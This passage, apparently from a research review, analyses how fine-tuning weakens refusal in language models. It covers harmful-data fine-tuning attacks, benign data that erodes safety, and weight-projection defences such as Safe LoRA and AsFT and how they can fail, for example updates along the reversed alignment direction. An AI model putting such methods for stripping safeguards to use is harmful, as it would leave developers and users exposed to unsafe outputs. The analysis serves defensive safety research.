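For the general case, Springer and colleagues prove a lower bound on the movement into the sensitive subspace, weighted by F:

```
drift ≥ (γ/2) t² − ε t − (a term of order t³)
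```

Here t is continuous training time, which for plain gradient descent is roughly the number of steps times the learning rate. The loss of safety is about half the square of the drift, so it grows as t⁴ when the first term dominates. This is the paper's "quartic scaling law".

The t⁴ law and the curvature argument behind it apply to benign fine-tunes, not direct attacks. If the gradient points into the sensitive subspace from the start, as it probably does when the training answers comply with harmful requests, drift grows in proportion to t and the loss of safety in proportion to t², which is much larger than t⁴ early in training. Ten harmful examples can break refusal without the curvature effect.

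### How well the argument holds up

The drift bound is negative until t reaches 2ε/γ, so it guarantees nothing before then. If ε is 0.01 and γ is 1, the guarantee begins at t = 0.02. The proof in the appendix multiplies εt by the square root of F's largest value, which gives a less favourable bound. If that value is 100, the guarantee begins at t = 0.2. The theorem also stops applying beyond some later time t₀, which the paper does not estimate for any model.

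The step from drift to loss has a more serious gap. The proof approximates the loss with a quadratic formula and subtracts an error of order t³ to allow for the approximation. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴ (0.001 versus 0.0001 at t = 0.1), so the fourth-power term can outweigh the error only later in training, when the theorem may no longer apply.

The fourth power may still be correct. If the initial direction has no first-order effect on the model's refusals, their probabilities initially change at most in proportion to t². KL divergence grows with the square of that change, so at most in proportion to t⁴. This limits how fast safety can decline at the start, but it doesn't mean that safety must decline.

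Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable" for a model and dataset that meet their condition. Whether real models and datasets meet it depends on γ, the strength of the curvature coupling. They did not compute γ because they considered it impractical, but it may be more feasible than they thought. Software can calculate Hg without building the matrix H, and Shiromani calculated the exact effect of F on individual directions in models with up to 8 billion weights.

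Their own results include fine-tunes that did no measurable damage. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 1.11 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, and 1.10 after LoRA fine-tuning on either dialogue summaries or school mathematics.

The experiments tested low-rank sensitivity and found that a few directions accounted for most of the curvature in each matrix in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. But Springer and colleagues estimated F from 100 safe answers, and a matrix built from 100 gradients has a rank of at most 100 in any model. The low rank is therefore partly a product of the method, though the steep decline among the largest values is informative. Their other experiment compared an overlap score with harmfulness after training.

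Neither experiment tracked the loss of safety over time, and no published study appears to have tested the fourth-power law. Researchers could test it fairly simply by saving a model at many points early in a benign fine-tune, measuring the KL divergence on refusals at each one, and plotting it against training time on log-log axes. A slope of 4 would support the law, while a slope of 2 would indicate that training had pointed into the sensitive subspace from the beginning.

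If a path curved into sensitive directions, its leverage would rise as it moved away from the start. In the closest existing data, from Shiromani's supervised fine-tuning runs on Qwen2.5 models, leverage instead fell with distance at every learning rate tested. Those runs measured leverage on general text, however, and a path could lose leverage over general text while gaining it over refusals.

Springer and colleagues also propose that the law explains why refusal seems to collapse suddenly. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) gives an account that can produce the same pattern without the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. It tracks the probability p that the model's answer will be aligned, and its formula for the change in p contains the factor p(1 − p). This factor is about 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.25 at p = 0.5, so a model that almost always refuses would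 change slowly at first and then up to 25 times faster, even if training pushed equally hard throughout.

Huang and colleagues criticise purely geometric explanations for not showing how changing the weights alters the probabilities of particular answers. In their formula, the first tokens of an answer usually count most, because the model is less likely to reach any particular later point in the answer. This fits the harmful fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which quickly learned to begin its answers with "Sure, here is".

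## Is there one direction that leads out of the basin?

A short fine-tune can undo refusal if it moves the weights in a sensitive direction. If every harmful fine-tune moved them in the same direction, a weights-only test could simply measure how far an update goes in that direction and flag the updates that go too far. Several research groups have proposed candidate directions, usually to build a defence that removes or blocks the dangerous part of an update. Some of their answers seem to contradict each other.

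### Safe LoRA

Most of these methods start from the alignment direction, the aligned model's weights minus those of its base model. For a single matrix it is

```
V = W_aligned − W_base
```

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, assume that V holds the effect of alignment training and that an update becomes dangerous when it deviates from V. They let a user fine-tune with LoRA as usual and then correct the update one matrix at a time. The correction projects the update onto the space spanned by V's columns:

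```
projected update = Ĉ ΔW,   where Ĉ = V (VᵀV)⁻¹ Vᵀ
```

They then calculate the cosine similarity between the update and its projection, and replace the update with the projection if the similarity is below a threshold τ. For example, suppose ΔW is the single column (3, 4) and V's columns all lie along the first axis. The projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 0.6, so they would replace the update if τ were 0.7 but keep it if τ were 0.5.

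The method needs no data and no further training. For Llama-2-7B-chat, which scored 1.06 for harmfulness on GPT-4's five-point scale before fine-tuning and had an ASR of 3.0%, the results were:

| Training data | Harmfulness, plain LoRA | Harmfulness, Safe LoRA | ASR, plain LoRA | ASR, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 4.66 | 1.06 | 95.8% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and the same 100 | 2.63 | 1.30 | 45.5% | 8.8% |
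| Alpaca | 2.25 | 1.09 | 86.7% | 6.7% |

After training a model on purely harmful examples, Hsu and colleagues projected every matrix that LoRA had changed. After the dialogue training, they projected only 7 of 64, and the model kept most of what it had learned. Its summaries overlapped with reference summaries by 34% before fine-tuning, 50.7% after plain LoRA and 49.8% after the projection.

Other researchers had mixed results with Safe LoRA. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) trained two newer models on 19,000 instruction-following examples and 1,000 harmful ones. Safe LoRA lowered the ASR from 48.9% to 4.0% on Gemma-3-4B, but on Llama-3.2-3B the ASR was 60.6% without it and 62.1% with it. They used the released code's default threshold of 0.5 for both models, so a different threshold might have worked better on Llama. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that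 evaluations of such defences also differ in the layers they adapt, the LoRA settings, the test questions and the judge.

### What the projection removes

If V is a square matrix of full rank, Ĉ is the identity matrix, and the projection changes nothing. The query and value matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama-2-7B are square, with 4,096 rows and columns. Yet projecting with Ĉ lowered harmfulness from 4.66 to 1.18, so either V lacked full rank or rounding errors in computing the inverse changed the result.

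In their main experiments they used a faster approximation:

```
C = V Vᵀ / ‖V‖
```

C multiplies V's i-th singular direction by σᵢ²/‖V‖, where σᵢ is the singular value, or the strength of V in that direction. C is therefore not a true projection, which would either keep each direction unchanged or remove it. Doubling V would double C. The squared singular values sum to ‖V‖², so for a matrix with n rows the average multiplier is ‖V‖/n.

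The weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lie at a distance of 26 from those of its base model. If that distance is spread evenly over about 200 matrices, ‖V‖ is a little under 2 for each. With ‖V‖ = 2 and n = 4,096, the average multiplier is about 0.0005, so an update in a typical direction would shrink to about one two-thousandth of its length. More of the update would remain only if V were concentrated in a few directions and the update lay along them.

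The results on purely harmful data look much like what deleting the update would produce. MT-Bench is a test of general conversation scored from 1 to 10:

| | Before fine-tuning | After plain LoRA | After Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, harmfulness | 1.058 | 4.66 | 1.055 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, MT-Bench | 6.31 | 4.54 | 6.34 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, harmfulness | 1.097 | 4.637 | 1.10 |
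| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MT-Bench | 5.18 | 5.85 | 5.05 |

In Llama-3, fine-tuning had raised the MT-Bench score, and that gain disappeared along with the harm.

The dialogue experiment is better evidence for the method because 57 of the 64 matrices kept their full updates. It suggests that the damage in that run depended on the few matrices whose updates had the lowest similarity scores. To find out whether V matters beyond selecting those matrices, one could delete their seven updates entirely and see whether the model behaves differently.

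The choice of unaligned model hardly matters either. Hsu and colleagues got almost the same harmfulness scores when they replaced the base model in the formula with a chat model they had fine-tuned on harmful data. *SafeMERGE* (2025) reports that most projections on Qwen-2 stayed the same whether the subspace came from the base model or from a model trained on 500 safety examples.

### The narrow safety basin

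*AsFT*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, uses the same alignment direction but constrains the update during training. They drew safety maps with the alignment direction on one axis and the direction of a harmful fine-tune on the other. The safe region was long and thin, and they called it the "narrow safety basin". The longest safe steps they measured were:

| Direction | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
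|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.129 | 0.659 | 0.307 |
| Harmful fine-tune | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

They also trained Llama-2-7B on between 10 and 500 harmful examples and found the updates almost exactly at right angles to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006. A defender cannot know in advance which way a harmful update will point, so they treat everything orthogonal to the alignment direction as potentially harmful. Their training objective adds a penalty for it:

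```
loss = task loss + λ ‖(I − C) ΔW‖²
```

Here C projects the update onto the alignment direction, using the exact formula from Safe LoRA, and I − C keeps the rest. The constant λ sets the penalty's strength and is normally 1. If the alignment direction is (1, 0), the penalty is 4² = 16 for an update of (3, 4) and zero for an update of (3, 0).

The paper reports that AsFT reduces harmful behaviour "by up to 7.60%" and improves task performance by 3.44%. Both figures are differences in percentage points from Safe LoRA, averaged over four tasks on Llama-2-7B. A tenth of the training examples were harmful, and the harmful score is the share of unsafe answers to new malicious requests:

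| Method | Average harmful score | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 35.50% | 63.10% |
| Safe LoRA | 14.50% | 62.19% |
| Lisa, starting from the aligned model | 10.80% | 63.02% |
| AsFT | 6.90% | 65.63% |

AsFT's gains over Safe LoRA are real, but Safe LoRA was not the safest alternative. Lisa, which alternates between safety training and task training and limits how far the model drifts, had a lower harmful score. AsFT beat Lisa by 3.90 points in safety and 2.61 in accuracy. The words "up to" are also misleading, because 7.60 is the average safety gap between AsFT and Safe LoRA across four tasks. The largest gap was in school mathematics, where Safe LoRA had a harmful score of 36.0% and AsFT 14.4%. The average gap over the other three tasks was about 3 points.

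### Nearly every direction is orthogonal

In a space with 7 billion dimensions, one is the alignment direction and all the others are orthogonal to it, so almost any update lies almost entirely in the directions that AsFT penalises. Peng and colleagues made their maps along random directions, which are also nearly orthogonal to the alignment direction. Llama-2 stayed safe over long stretches of them, so being orthogonal to the alignment direction cannot be what makes an update harmful.

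Yang and colleagues argue that harmful updates are more orthogonal to the alignment direction than chance would predict, because random directions had an average cosine of 0.0085 with it, about 13 times that of harmful updates. But a random direction in the full weight space should have a cosine of about 0.00001. The reported value is some 700 times larger and hardly varies between draws, so they probably didn't measure it over all the weights at once, or the directions weren't fully random. Harmful updates have a larger cosine than the expected value, which puts them closer to the alignment direction than chance would. The table of cosines also leaves out benign updates, which a detector would have to tell apart from harmful ones.

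The penalty's effect depends on how C represents the alignment direction. If C represents it as one long vector, as in the cosine measurements, a cosine of 0.0006 means that less than a millionth of a harmful update's squared length lies along it. The penalty then applies to practically the whole update, so AsFT amounts to a general penalty on the update's length. If C comes from a matrix V of full rank, I − C is zero and there is no penalty. That can't be what happened in training, because AsFT clearly had an effect. A matrix of lower rank would give a result between these two cases.

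Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite constraint, penalising only movement along the alignment direction, and the harmful score stayed high at every setting of λ. They take this as evidence that the direction of the constraint matters, but one would expect the same result if there was hardly any movement along that direction. A better control would be an equally strong penalty on the whole update.

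For models whose base version isn't public, the paper suggests estimating a harmful direction from harmful data and steering training away from it. This variant comes closer to testing whether there is a single dangerous direction. It lowered the average harmful score on a news classification task from 14.8% to 9.0%, while the original method, which constrains nearly every direction, lowered it to 3.2%.

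### Back towards the base model

*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026), by Poppi and Lukas, appears to give the opposite answer. They argue that the long early phase of training leaves a dominant pattern of behaviour, and that alignment is only a shallow shift away from it. Later fine-tuning, even on harmless data, tends to pull the model back. Huang and colleagues list a related idea, reversion towards the pretraining distribution, among the existing explanations for the loss of alignment.

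Poppi and Lukas define a "reversion direction", v_rev, from the model's training history and measure how closely the drift caused by fine-tuning follows it. In their main experiments, the cosine between the drift and v_rev was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by the twentieth, when about 42% of the drift's squared length lay along v_rev. They then blocked movement along v_rev during training. After 100 steps, the cosine was −0.21 instead of 0.65, and harmfulness was 8.5% (± 1.5) instead of 19.0% (± 4.0), with little loss in task performance.

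The cosines were higher than those for 99% of random directions in all 24 comparisons, but this is fairly weak evidence. A model's internal states vary much more in some directions than in others, so two unrelated kinds of drift could easily overlap more than random directions do. The blocking experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the outcome. Poppi and Lukas conclude that v_rev helps cause early reversion in their set-up, but they explicitly don't claim that it is the only safety direction.

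This drift is a change in the model's internal states, not its weights. Measuring it requires running the model on prompts, so a weights-only test cannot use v_rev directly.

### Can both be dangerous?

An update can be nearly orthogonal to the alignment direction and still have a small component pointing backward along it. If alignment points along (1, 0), the update (−0.1, 2) has a cosine of about −0.05 with that direction but still moves the model back by 0.1. The two accounts conflict only if both are meant to describe the whole update.

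They also describe different spaces, one of weights and the other of internal states. The harmful fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct changed the weights so little that, even if it had moved them straight back towards the base model, it would have covered only about 0.3% of the distance. Peng and colleagues found that refusal stayed level near the chat model along such a line in Llama-2, so moving such a short way back would probably do little. A harmful fine-tune must therefore restore the base model's compliant behaviour by another route. Its weights can move sideways from that line while its internal states move back towards those of an unaligned model.

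Moving far enough from the aligned model along −V is certainly dangerous, because that line leads to the base model. Safe LoRA and AsFT don't protect against this, because their projections are the same for V and −V (the two minus signs cancel). The update ΔW = −V turns the aligned model into the base model, yet the exact projection leaves this update unchanged with a perfect similarity score, and AsFT's penalty for it is zero. The table of safe step lengths also gives only one length for the alignment direction, without separating steps towards the base model from steps away from it.

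*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a method that does take sign into account. At each training step it compares the gradient of the user's task with the gradient of a safety objective. If their dot product is negative, so that learning the task would make the model less safe, it removes the opposing part:

```
g′ = g_user − (g_user · g_align / ‖g_align‖²) g_align
```

With g_align = (1, 0), a task gradient of (−3, 4) becomes (0, 4), while (3, 4) is unchanged. If AsFT used the same reference direction, it would penalise the 4 in both cases but not the −3. The two methods would therefore treat different components of the (−3, 4) update as dangerous.

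In practice, the safety gradient and the alignment direction differ. The safety gradient is the direction that would make refusals more likely, starting from the model's current weights. The alignment direction is the net change in weights from the base model to the chat model, and most of the training behind that change taught the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. An update could therefore point against one direction and be orthogonal to the other.

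### Do harmful updates favour the alignment subspace?

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, by Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, is the most thorough challenge to all these methods. Defences based on projection depend on there being a subspace where changes affect safety but not other abilities. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested whether the alignment direction contains anything specific to safety, using Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights.

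They applied a singular value decomposition to V in each matrix and took its top k output directions, the columns of a matrix U_k. This gives two projections:

```
P = U_k U_kᵀ

parallel:    keep P ΔW
orthogonal:  keep (I − P) ΔW
```

Parallel projection keeps only the part of an update inside the alignment subspace, and orthogonal projection removes that part. One control used k of V's singular directions chosen at random, and another used the top singular directions of a random matrix. The tests were also repeated with a subspace from models trained only on safe answers, so that V would contain less general instruction-following.

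To see how much of an update lies inside the subspace, they calculated the energy-kept ratio:

```
energy kept = ‖P ΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²
```

For the update (3, 4) and a subspace along the first axis, the share of the update's squared length that lies in the subspace is 9/25, or 0.36. This share is the square of the Safe LoRA similarity score in the earlier example, and the same relation holds for any exact projection.

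They fine-tuned each model on 20,000 mathematics problems for a useful update and on 4,000 unsafe answers for a harmful one. Energy rose linearly with the number of directions, equally for both updates and all three kinds of subspace, so neither update had more energy in the alignment subspace than in the others. Hsu and colleagues had treated a large distance between an update and its projection as a sign that a model "has been trained in an unsafe direction", but training on mathematics would produce the same sign.

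Energy shows where an update lies, but not what each part of it does. The researchers therefore applied parallel projection and tested the resulting models. For Llama-2-7B, accuracy is on school mathematics after useful training, and harmfulness is a score from 1 to 5 after harmful training:

| Share of directions kept | 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy (0.20 before training, 0.30 after)** | | | | | |
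| Top alignment directions | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Random choice of V's directions | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Directions from a random matrix | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| **Harmfulness (1.74 before training, 3.41 after)** | | | | | |
| Top alignment directions | 1.81 | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.90 | 3.15 |
| Random choice of V's directions | 1.74 | 1.91 | 2.09 | 2.63 | 3.13 |
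| Directions from a random matrix | 1.77 | 1.91 | 2.15 | 2.57 | 3.03 |

The part of an update inside the alignment subspace had more effect than an equally large part outside it, whether the training was useful or harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along the directions in this subspace has a large effect on behaviour.

Their numbers are less symmetrical than this conclusion suggests. The next table uses their scores to work out how much of the total change from fine-tuning survived when they kept half the directions:

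| Model | Maths gain kept, alignment | Maths gain kept, random choice | Added harm kept, alignment | Added harm kept, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52% | 43% | 56% | 45% |
| Llama-2-7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 21% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 43% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 29% | 0% | 44% | 28% |

In four of the five models, using the alignment directions instead of random ones made a bigger difference to harm than to mathematics, though only slightly in Llama-3.2-1B. Some of this may be noise, because the accuracy scores have only two decimal places and keeping 99% of the directions still lowered Llama-2's harmfulness from 3.41 to between 3.03 and 3.15. Even so, the alignment directions may matter somewhat more for refusal than for mathematics.

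That would help explain why changes in the subspace do damage, but it wouldn't help a detector. A weights-only test can measure how much of an update lies there, but useful and harmful updates were the same on that measure.

### Removing the subspace

If harm came from one part of the weight space, removing that part from an update should make a model safer with little loss of accuracy. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, using orthogonal projection to remove alignment directions from the update. As they removed more of these directions, harmfulness and accuracy fell together. This was slightly worse than removing random directions, because accuracy fell faster while harmfulness fell at about the same rate.

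Tests on the two smaller Qwen models ruled out some simpler explanations. Scores on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, barely changed with any of the projections, so general ability had not collapsed. The models refused at most about 6% of harmless requests, so they had not become safer by refusing everything. Projecting one layer at a time did not separate safety from learning in any of the ten layers tested. The weight experiments gave the same results for a Llama-3.2-1B model whose safety training used DPO.

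### Which updates overlap most?

A safety subspace might exist somewhere outside the top alignment directions. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates with each other. For each update they took the smallest set of singular directions that held a given share of its energy, then measured the overlap between two such sets, Q₁ and Q₂:

```
overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀ Q₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)
```

Here k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions in the two sets. The overlap is 1 if the smaller subspace lies inside the larger and 0 if they are orthogonal. In a space with d dimensions, the overlap expected by chance is max(k₁, k₂)/d. For example, if two 10-dimensional subspaces of a 100-dimensional space share four directions and are otherwise orthogonal, their overlap is 0.4, compared with 0.1 expected by chance.

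The study compared the useful update, the harmful update and the reversed alignment update, −V, which it treats as a second harmful update because it leads back to the base model. If safety had its own subspace, the harmful update and −V should overlap most. Every pair overlapped more than expected by chance, but the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. The harmful update and −V were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. When V came from the models trained only on safe answers, it overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the harmful one.

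Shared training conditions may account for part of this. The useful and harmful updates started from the same model and used the same optimiser and learning rate, whereas V is the result of a developer's much longer training from a different starting point. Updates trained in the same way could look alike even if their data differed. This is still a problem for a detector, because an attacker's update and an ordinary user's would resemble each other in the same way.

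### How far the objection reaches

Ponkshe and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only linear subspaces. They took their candidate safety subspaces from the top singular vectors of a weight difference, but there are other ways to construct them. Wei and colleagues, for instance, subtracted the directions that matter for utility before removing anything. Springer and colleagues, who attribute damage from benign fine-tuning to curvature-driven drift, take their sensitive directions from the Fisher information matrix.

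*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a subspace built from the model's inputs. It collects the inputs X that reach a matrix while the aligned model is refusing harmful requests, then constructs a projection Π that removes the part of an update that acts on them:

```
ΔW ← ΔW Π,   so that (ΔW Π) X ≈ 0
```

If the harmful requests all produce inputs along the first coordinate, Π sets the first column of ΔW to zero, so the matrix gives the same output for those requests as it did before fine-tuning. This is much closer to a definition of "does not affect refusal" than the alignment direction is. The output stays the same only for requests similar to those in the sample, and only if the inputs to the matrix don't change, which they may if fine-tuning changes earlier layers. The experiments by Ponkshe and colleagues provide little evidence about this method, because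 their projections act on a matrix's outputs rather than its inputs.

How a model learned to refuse may matter too. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that refusal training with LoRA produces a low-rank update that is largely orthogonal to the original model's transformations and barely affects general ability. If so, a developer could add safety in a form that is easier to separate from the model's other abilities. But most of the models in this research were trained for safety and many other purposes at once. Also, a safety update that is orthogonal to the original weights could still share directions with later fine-tunes.

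Subspace overlap is also a weak test of whether two groups of points can be told apart. For example, the points (1, 0.1), (2, 0.1) and (3, 0.1) span the same plane as the points (1, −0.1), (2, −0.1) and (3, −0.1), and both groups have most of their energy along the first axis, but the sign of the second coordinate separates them perfectly.

Ponkshe and colleagues found something similar when they compared models' internal states on harmful and harmless prompts. The subspaces for the two kinds of prompt overlapped, sometimes more than those for two sets of harmful prompts, and they concluded that safety "is not linearly separable". Yet a linear classifier that Cao and colleagues trained on such states had an AUROC of at least 0.98. Harmful and useful weight updates could likewise share a subspace but differ in sign or in how they combine its directions. The energy and overlap measures would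 not detect such a difference because they do not depend on sign.

### Does the constraint just shrink the update?

Safe LoRA and AsFT made models safer in many experiments, despite the finding that their reference direction isn't specific to safety. Smaller updates may explain this, since they do less damage whatever their direction. If shrinking an update restores refusal faster than it weakens the new skill, it will look like a targeted defence.

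The random controls of Ponkshe and colleagues are a rough test, but they suggest that shrinkage can explain some of a defence's success, depending on the model. In one control using the mixed training data, models kept 75% of the update's directions, chosen from a random matrix. Llama-2-7B kept about 70% of its gain in mathematics but only 48% of the added harm, and Llama-3.2-1B kept 63% and 49%. The projection therefore improved the balance between gain and harm in both Llama models, even though it had nothing to do with safety. It made the balance worse in the two larger Qwen models; Qwen-2.5-3B, for example, kept 33% of the gain and 54% of the harm.

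Marchenko Breneur and colleagues make shrinkage an explicit part of their method. CSULoRA splits a LoRA update into four blocks, according to whether it lies inside or outside the main alignment directions on the input side and on the output side. It leaves the block that is inside on both sides alone and divides each of the others by 1 + λ, where

```
λ = (energy of the block) / (energy of the inside block + 5% of the total energy)
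```

If the inside block has 10% of the energy and another block has 70%, λ for the other block is 0.70/0.15, or about 4.7, which shrinks that block to 18% of its size. An update wholly outside on both sides would shrink to 1/21 of its size.

The results were much better than Safe LoRA's. On Llama-3.2-3B, the ASR fell from 60.6% to 1.7%, and the model kept about 60% of its gain in instruction-following. On Gemma-3-4B, the ASR fell from 48.9% to 1.4%, and instruction-following was slightly better than with plain LoRA. Both models refused more often than they had before fine-tuning.

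Marchenko Breneur and colleagues concede that their subspace may be "entangled with non-safety-related learning directions". They compared CSULoRA with five other defences, but not with a LoRA update shrunk by the same factor in every direction. That control would need only a multiplication, with no training, and would show how much of the improvement depends on the alignment direction.

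## Do benign fine-tunes leave the basin too?

Neither the length of an update nor its overlap with the alignment direction separates harmful fine-tunes from benign ones. The basin could still help tell them apart if harmful training always took a model out of it and benign training did not. Researchers can check this by fine-tuning models on both kinds of data and measuring how often they comply with harmful requests, known as the attack success rate (ASR). If the basin's edge is set at an ASR of 10%, for example, many benign fine-tunes leave the basin and some harmful ones stay in it.

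### Harmful training, with and without safe examples

Peng and colleagues plotted Llama-2-7B-chat's path out of the basin over five epochs of training on 100 harmful examples. They drew the path along the line to the final model, which had an ASR of 95%, so it had to end outside the basin. The plot does show that the model left gradually, over several epochs, but it doesn't show any movement away from the line. With 10 to 100 harmful examples, both Llama-2 and Vicuna ended far outside the basin (ASR 85–97%).

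Peng and colleagues then mixed the 100 harmful examples with 100 safe ones and trained both models for ten epochs. Llama-2's ASR stayed at 0.2%, and Vicuna's fell to 1.3%. The mixed run used 2,000 examples, counting repeats, and the purely harmful run only 500, so less training can't explain why the models stayed safe. On a two-dimensional map, the harmful run left the basin, while the mixed run stayed at the bottom.

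Half of the target answers in the mixture complied with harmful requests, but a test that looked for models outside the basin would miss this fine-tune. The result covers only AdvBench requests, so it doesn't show whether the models would repeat the harmful answers they were trained on.

### How often benign data weakens refusal

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that ordinary instruction data such as Alpaca can weaken refusal too, though less than harmful data. In 2024, He, Xia and Henderson looked for the benign examples that do the most damage. One of their methods ranks examples higher if they push the weights in the same direction as harmful examples and away from the direction of safe ones.

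*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) reran that method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had an ASR of 3.5% on HarmBench. Training on 1,000 random examples from Dolly raised the ASR to 20%, and training on the 1,000 top-ranked examples raised it to 85%. The 1,000 bottom-ranked examples raised it to 43%, more than the random examples did, so the method was much better at finding dangerous examples than safe ones.

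The broadest recent survey covers four models and up to five kinds of benign data. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, trained each model for one epoch with LoRA and averaged its refusal rate over seven safety tests. The table gives the change in percentage points:

| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | Dolly | Medical | Legal |
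|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | | |

The refusal rate fell in 15 of the 16 cases, and by more than 10 points in 11. The median change across all 16 was a drop of about 25 points. Fine-tuning on mathematics did little harm to any of the models. Springer and colleagues, who tested seven datasets, also found that school mathematics left Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct about as safe as before. After fine-tuning on code, Llama-3.2-3B lost most of its refusals, while Qwen3-4B lost almost none. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smallest changes may be noise.

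The average also hides large differences between tests. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench, so whether it is inside the basin depends on which requests are used to define the basin.

Fine-tuning a model several times can do further damage. In their study of example selection, Bach and colleagues used LoRA to train each of three models on Dolly, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. Over the four stages, the attack success rate averaged 44% for Llama-3.1-8B, 37% for Qwen2.5-7B and 17% for Qwen3-4B.

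Some benign fine-tuning runs barely make a model more harmful. In the control runs of *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), three current models from the Llama and Qwen families scored between 1.00 and 1.13 out of 5 for harmfulness on AdvBench after 300 steps of training on a cleaned version of Alpaca. After 300 steps on harmful data, the same models scored between 4.59 and 4.74. Harmful data can therefore stand out clearly when the amount of training is equal, but someone who has only the finished weights usually doesn't know how long the training lasted.

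### Models that recognise harm but comply

Zhang and colleagues also examined what benign training changes inside Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They averaged the model's internal states at the end of 100 harmful requests, did the same for 100 harmless ones, and used the difference as a "harmfulness" direction. They derived a "compliance" direction from the internal states during harmful answers and refusals to the same requests. They then measured a separate set of harmful requests along both directions, before and after benign fine-tuning.

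From the middle layers onwards, the compliance scores rose considerably, while the harmfulness scores hardly changed. Harmful and harmless requests also remained in clearly separate clusters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model can still distinguish the two but has become more likely to comply. This fits with Cao and colleagues' finding that their classifier could still rank requests by harmfulness after refusal had weakened.

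Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *When Safety Routing Breaks* using a "logit lens", which translates each layer's internal state into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. In a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, words that begin a refusal still grew stronger towards the last layers, but words that begin a compliant answer grew even stronger.

Their other internal experiment is less informative. They copied the aligned model's state after the final layer into the fine-tuned model, which restored 96.9% of the original margin between refusal and compliance. The state after the final layer determines the next token almost completely, so copying it would restore refusal no matter where the damage had occurred.

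Refusal was also easy to recover. Training on ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0% in models that had lost refusal after 100 benign examples. A model can leave the basin or return to it after training on just ten examples.

### Which benign examples do the damage

DataShield scores training examples by compliance. An example scores high if its target answer lies much further along the compliance direction than the answer the original model would give. To test the scores, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples at a time, always with the same LoRA settings. The table gives the ASR on HarmBench:

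| Model and data | Original model | Random examples | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 3.5% | 18.5% | 51.5% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 3.5% | 20.0% | 86.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 14.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 9.5% | 13.0% | 85.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 6.5% | 9.0% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 6.5% | 10.5% | 88.0% | 8.5% |

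Fine-tuning on a thousand examples from the same public dataset could leave a model with an ASR of 0% or more than 80%, depending on the examples. In five of the six cases, the lowest-scoring examples made the model safer than the original. After training on the highest-scoring Dolly examples, all three models were about as unsafe as Llama-2 was after Peng and colleagues trained it on ten harmful examples, although the two studies used different tests.

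A small group of bad examples does not account for all of the damage. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 Dolly examples, its attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 9.5% to 80%. Removing the highest-scoring fifth of the examples before training lowered the rate to 37.5%, still about four times that of the original model.

Researchers disagree about what the damaging examples have in common. Zhang and colleagues report that open-ended questions are more likely to weaken safety and that their answers tend to be long. Bach and colleagues attribute the damage to examples with large gradients, which in Dolly were mostly tasks with short answers, such as classification. They suggest that aligned models normally write at length, so a one-word target forces a large change.

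The two methods may be finding different things. Training losses are usually averaged over the tokens of an answer, and an average over a few tokens varies more than an average over many, so selecting large gradients will favour short answers whatever their effect on safety. The large-gradient examples raised the ASR on AdvBench to 15–18%, far below the figures for DataShield's highest-scoring Dolly examples. The benchmarks, judges and settings differ, so this comparison is rough, but compliance seems to predict damage better than answer length does.

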